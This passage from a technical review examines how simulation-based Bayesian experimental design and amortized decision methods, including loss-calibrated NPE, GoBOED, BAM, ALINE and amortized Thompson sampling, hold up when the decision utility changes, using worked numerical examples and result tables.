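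If a network can output only a single normal distribution, the training loss of neural posterior estimation (NPE) is lowest when that distribution has the same mean (0.8) and variance (6.76) as the exact posterior. The chance of exceeding 6 then appears to be only 2.3% and the expected cost of running 0.46, so the operator keeps the reactor on. A loss-calibrated approximation might move the mean to 2.6 and keep the same width, which raises the estimated chance of exceeding 6 to 9.5% and leads to the right decision.

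That correction can make decisions worse if the utility changes. Suppose an engineer later wants the temperature estimate that minimizes expected squared error. The NPE approximation gives 0.8, with an expected loss of 6.76, while the loss-calibrated one gives 2.6, with an expected loss of 10.0. A network that could represent both peaks would have handled both decisions, so the case for loss calibration depends on how hard accurate posteriors are to learn.

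*Action-BED* avoids the posterior altogether. It trains a design policy π_d and an action policy π_a together to minimize

E [ ℓ( π_a(h_T), θ ) ]

where h_T is the history after T experiments and ℓ is the loss from the final action. Each training step draws a parameter, simulates an experiment, and computes the loss from the resulting action. This avoids the extra estimates for every simulated history that make EIG slow to compute. An action network for squared error has to learn only one number per parameter, the posterior mean. This is a good argument for training on the utility when the utility is certain. It also explains why so little remains to recompute when the utility changes.

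Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, use the utility to choose the experiment but keep it out of the network. (The "model uncertainty" in the title is uncertainty about the parameters. The likelihood is assumed correct.) Their method, GoBOED, works in two stages:

1. Train a posterior network once on simulated designs and outcomes, without any utility.
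2. For a candidate design, simulate outcomes and draw posterior samples for each. Find the cheapest action that meets the safety constraints under those samples, then adjust the design to lower the average cost.

The second stage requires a convex optimization problem, in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall. The program can then calculate how the minimum cost changes with each posterior sample, and through the samples, with the design. Go and colleagues prove that if the constraints depend on only some linear combinations of the parameters, reducing uncertainty in the other directions contributes nothing to this calculation. In the example with A and B, measuring B has no value under GoBOED if the cost depends only on A. This is why the method is efficient, and also why its data may not suit a different utility.

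One test of GoBOED used an epidemic model, in which the user picks one day to count infections and then sets quarantine rates at the lowest economic cost. Expected information gain (EIG) was highest on day 5, but the cost was close to its minimum from about day 7 to day 11. In a second test, the user picks one time for a blood sample and then finds the smallest dose that reaches a target concentration. EIG was highest at hour 17, which is within the near-optimal window of about hour 15 to hour 23, but the doses were lowest towards the end of that window.

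Because these windows are wide, the user can guard somewhat against a changed utility by choosing, among the designs that are nearly optimal for the decision, the one with the highest EIG. In the drug problem, that is hour 17 itself. However, the windows may be narrower than they look. When no action met the constraints in a simulated case, Go and colleagues assigned that case the average cost of the others, which hides the harm from a design that often leaves no safe option.

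If the utility changes before the experiment, GoBOED can keep its posterior network and repeat only the second stage. At the reported speeds and three to five steps per search, this would take roughly 20 to 33 minutes for the epidemic example and under a minute and a half for the drug example. But GoBOED plans a single measurement, and the user can't change the design after taking it.

### Why learn a posterior first

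A posterior can be used for decisions that nobody anticipated during training. In *Amortized Bayesian Decision Making for simulation-based models*, Gorecki, Macke and Deistler (2023) directly compared making decisions from a posterior with training on the cost.

Their first method, NPE-MC, trains an ordinary NPE network, draws 1,000 samples from its posterior, and averages the cost of each action over them. Their second, Bayesian amortized decision making (BAM), trains a network f to predict the expected cost of an action a from the data x:

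L(φ) = E [ ( f_φ(x, a) − c(θ, a) )² ]

During training, the network receives the data and a random action but not θ. Its best prediction is therefore the average of the cost c over the posterior, even though nobody computes that posterior.

The comparison covered seven decisions from four simulators, using between 500 and 100,000 simulations. The score was the extra loss from a method's action compared with the best action under the exact posterior, averaged over ten datasets.

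| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| One-parameter example | Both nearly optimal after about 1,000 simulations |
| Linear model, 10 parameters | Both good, NPE-MC slightly better |
| Epidemic | NPE-MC often needed ten times as many simulations as BAM; with 10,000, BAM's extra cost was almost ten times lower |
| Predators and prey, four decisions | BAM better on every decision at every number of simulations |

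Drawing only 10 or 100 samples changed the results of NPE-MC little, so its errors came from the posterior network. In a further test, the task was to decide from simulated brain activity whether a region needed no treatment, more tests or an intervention such as surgery. Both methods did similarly well after a few thousand simulations.

These results favor training on the cost when the posterior is hard to learn and the cost is fixed. Gorecki and colleagues note that learning the posterior instead supports other uses of the same data and requires no retraining when the cost changes.

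The second advantage matters less if only the final decision changes. BAM computes costs from stored pairs of parameters and data, so a user can apply a new cost function to the old simulations and retrain a small network without running the simulator again. Some changes require no retraining. If an action becomes unavailable, the user picks the best of the others, and if an action's cost rises by a fixed amount, the user adds that amount to its predicted cost. Retraining a design policy takes more computation, because a policy with a new objective chooses different experiments, and those need new simulations.

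Another option is to correct the decision instead of the posterior. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, and separately Vadera and colleagues, keep the approximate posterior and adjust how they make decisions from it. Gorecki and colleagues cite this work and expect similar corrections to help NPE when its posteriors are poor. The posterior would stay reusable, but the user would have to fit a new correction for each new utility.

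### Giving the network its objective as an input

A network can also train on many objectives and receive the current one as an input at deployment, much as it can receive the current prior through a context variable. *ALINE* does this for choosing experiments. Each training episode draws a target from a fixed list, such as one subset of the parameters or predictions at future inputs, and the policy receives that target along with the history. Attention links each candidate experiment to the target, so the policy can choose different experiments for different targets even when the history is the same.

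In the perception experiment, the policy chose stimuli near the estimated threshold when the target was the threshold and slope. When the target was the guess and lapse rates, it chose very weak and very strong stimuli, where a surprising answer probably reflects a guess or a lapse. It estimated these rates much better than QUEST+ did, and it ran about ten times faster than the conventional methods.

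In another test, a network that could choose data to predict an unknown function switched, without retraining, to inferring the settings that had generated the function. It assigned higher probability to the true settings than the two comparison methods did. In the example with A and B, such a policy would take four measurements of whichever quantity the user names. If the user changed the target after two measurements, the policy could use the other two to measure the new target.

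This flexibility is limited to the targets used in training, because the network has not learned to handle other subsets of parameters. The reward is also always a log-probability, so the user can change the target but not how heavily different errors are penalized.

*ALINE* also returns a separate distribution for each parameter. This is a problem in an epidemic model when the decision depends on the reproduction number, which is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The data might determine that ratio precisely while leaving each rate uncertain by 20%. Treating the two rates as independent would make the ratio seem uncertain by about 28%.

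The network in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) has an adjustable cost function. It takes a noisy measurement, the noise levels, the prior and the cost parameters, and returns an action. One cost parameter sets how much worse it is to overshoot a target than to undershoot it. The training loss is the cost of the action, so nobody has to supply the correct actions in advance. Training took about ten minutes. In the sensor example, such a network could take the required percentile as an input and return 0 for the 50th, 0.57 for the 90th and 1.04 for the 99th.

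The method needs samples from the exact posterior during training, which many simulators can't provide. It handles only the cost parameters varied in training, so a cost function of a new form needs a new network. It also doesn't choose experiments, but a design policy could take cost parameters as input in the same way. TNDP already has an input for facts about the task, such as a patient's characteristics. If TNDP were trained with many utilities and received the current one through that input, a doctor could change the score for unnecessary antibiotics without retraining it.

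Someone must still know the new utility well enough to enter it. Straub and colleagues built their network to infer people's costs from their behavior and found that costs are hard to separate from beliefs. A person who keeps throwing a bean bag too short may dislike overshooting or may expect the target to be closer. Similarly, a doctor who starts to prescribe fewer antibiotics may have become more worried about resistance or may believe that fewer patients have bacterial infections. In simulations, varying how clearly people could see the target helped separate the two explanations, and 90 trials split between two levels of clarity gave more precise estimates than 90 at one level.

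### Worst-case decisions cover changed conditions

A cautious user might prefer an action that does well even in the worst case. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, choose data for such decisions. The user names variables that may shift, such as a patient's cholesterol level, and a maximum shift ε. The best decision d is then

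d\* = argmax over d of min over x′ of U_d(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the measured value and U_d is the outcome of decision d. If one treatment gives 10 points at the measured cholesterol level but only 2 at a slightly different one, and another gives 8 at both, the rule selects the second. The method then looks for data that reduce uncertainty about which decision is best in this sense.

In a synthetic test with three treatments, Harikumar and colleagues shifted the chosen variable by up to 0.3 and scored the decisions on 5,000 shifted cases. Their method gave better outcomes than five other ways of choosing data, on average and in the worst cases. They also prove that a larger ε never raises the guaranteed outcome.

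This protects against changes in the variables that enter U_d, but not against changes in U_d itself. If a doctor starts to care about side effects that U_d leaves out, no value of ε accounts for that change. The maximin designs considered earlier have a similar limit, because they let the data-generating process vary but keep information as the objective.

One could extend the idea by taking the worst case over several utilities, but the chosen action depends on how the rule defines "worst case". After one positive test in the clinic, waiting is worth 34 points whether or not the doctor worries about resistance, while the antibiotic is worth 73 points without that worry and 19 with it. A doctor who maximizes the worst-case score therefore waits, but one who minimizes the largest regret prescribes the antibiotic, because prescribing can lose at most 16 points compared with the better action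 and waiting can lose 39. Both rules need a list of plausible utilities, so neither accounts for a utility that nobody foresaw.

### Keeping the posterior separate from the reward

Thompson sampling is a strategy for finding good actions while learning about a system. It draws one set of parameters from the posterior, takes the action that would be best for those parameters, observes the result and repeats. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (Kobiela and Gutmann, 2026) amortizes this strategy in two ways.

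The first way uses two networks. A posterior network maps the history to a distribution over parameters, and a policy maps any set of parameters to the action with the highest reward. Only the policy is trained on the reward, so if the reward changes, one can retrain the policy and keep the posterior network. The second way trains a single network, the action flow, to map the history directly to a distribution over the best actions. Its entire output depends on the old reward, so a new reward requires retraining both the policy and the action flow.

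Even in the two-network version, the posterior network isn't fully separate from the reward. Half of the actions in its training histories are random, and the other half come mostly from Thompson sampling with the original policy. The exact posterior for a given history doesn't depend on the reward, but the network will have been trained on fewer histories of the kind that a new reward leads to. The random actions help limit this problem.

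Their main experiment also shows how much the choice of objective can matter. A simulated laboratory tries to maximize production of a fluorescent protein in bacteria by choosing how strongly to activate a gene. It makes the first three choices using one of the criteria below and the fourth by maximizing expected production. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible production, averaged over 1,000 simulated laboratories.

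| Criterion for the first three choices | Regret of the final choice | Total regret over all four |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest immediate regret | 0.111 | 0.97 |
| Lowest regret one step later | 0.007 | 6.09 |
| Most information about the best action | 0.009 | 6.62 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.013 | 0.89 |
| Plain Thompson sampling | 0.027 | 1.31 |
| Random | 0.057 | 6.11 |

The two result columns amount to two utilities. A laboratory that cares only about the final design should look one step ahead. If it later finds that poor results along the way also mattered, its total regret is almost seven times that of information-directed sampling. That method divides the squared immediate regret by the information gained and picks the action with the lowest ratio. A laboratory that minimizes immediate regret ends with a final regret 16 times that of looking one step ahead. Information-directed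 sampling does well on both utilities. However, both reward the same protein, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the laboratory needed to know about something else.

### Few direct tests

In most comparisons between objectives, researchers choose experiments for information and score them on a decision, as with day 5 in the epidemic model and QUEST+ in the perception experiment. They less often do the reverse. *Action-BED* reports that policies trained on other losses often reach a higher EIG than earlier methods. This is encouraging, but as Kobiela and Gutmann describe it, the loss often measures how close the action is to the true parameters, which already rewards learning about all of them. In the example with A and B, minimizing the sum of the two squared errors leads to two measurements of each, as maximizing EIG does.

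None of these studies trains a design policy for one decision and then evaluates the data it collects on a decision left out of training. Huang and colleagues noted this risk for TNDP but did not test it. The threefold loss in the example with A and B was calculated for a toy problem, and the size of the loss for a trained policy on a realistic task is unknown.

The software for such a test now exists. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that separates the policy from the objective, so a researcher could train a policy on one utility and score the experiments it chooses on another. In the paper's large benchmark, a well-tuned fixed set of experiments did surprisingly well on several popular tasks, so policies trained for different utilities might score alike there simply because adapting to the data matters little. Older policies also improved substantially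 when Kerrigan and colleagues gave them the number of the current step as an input. The policies in a test of utility shift should therefore share the same architecture, so that a difference in design isn't mistaken for an effect of the utility.
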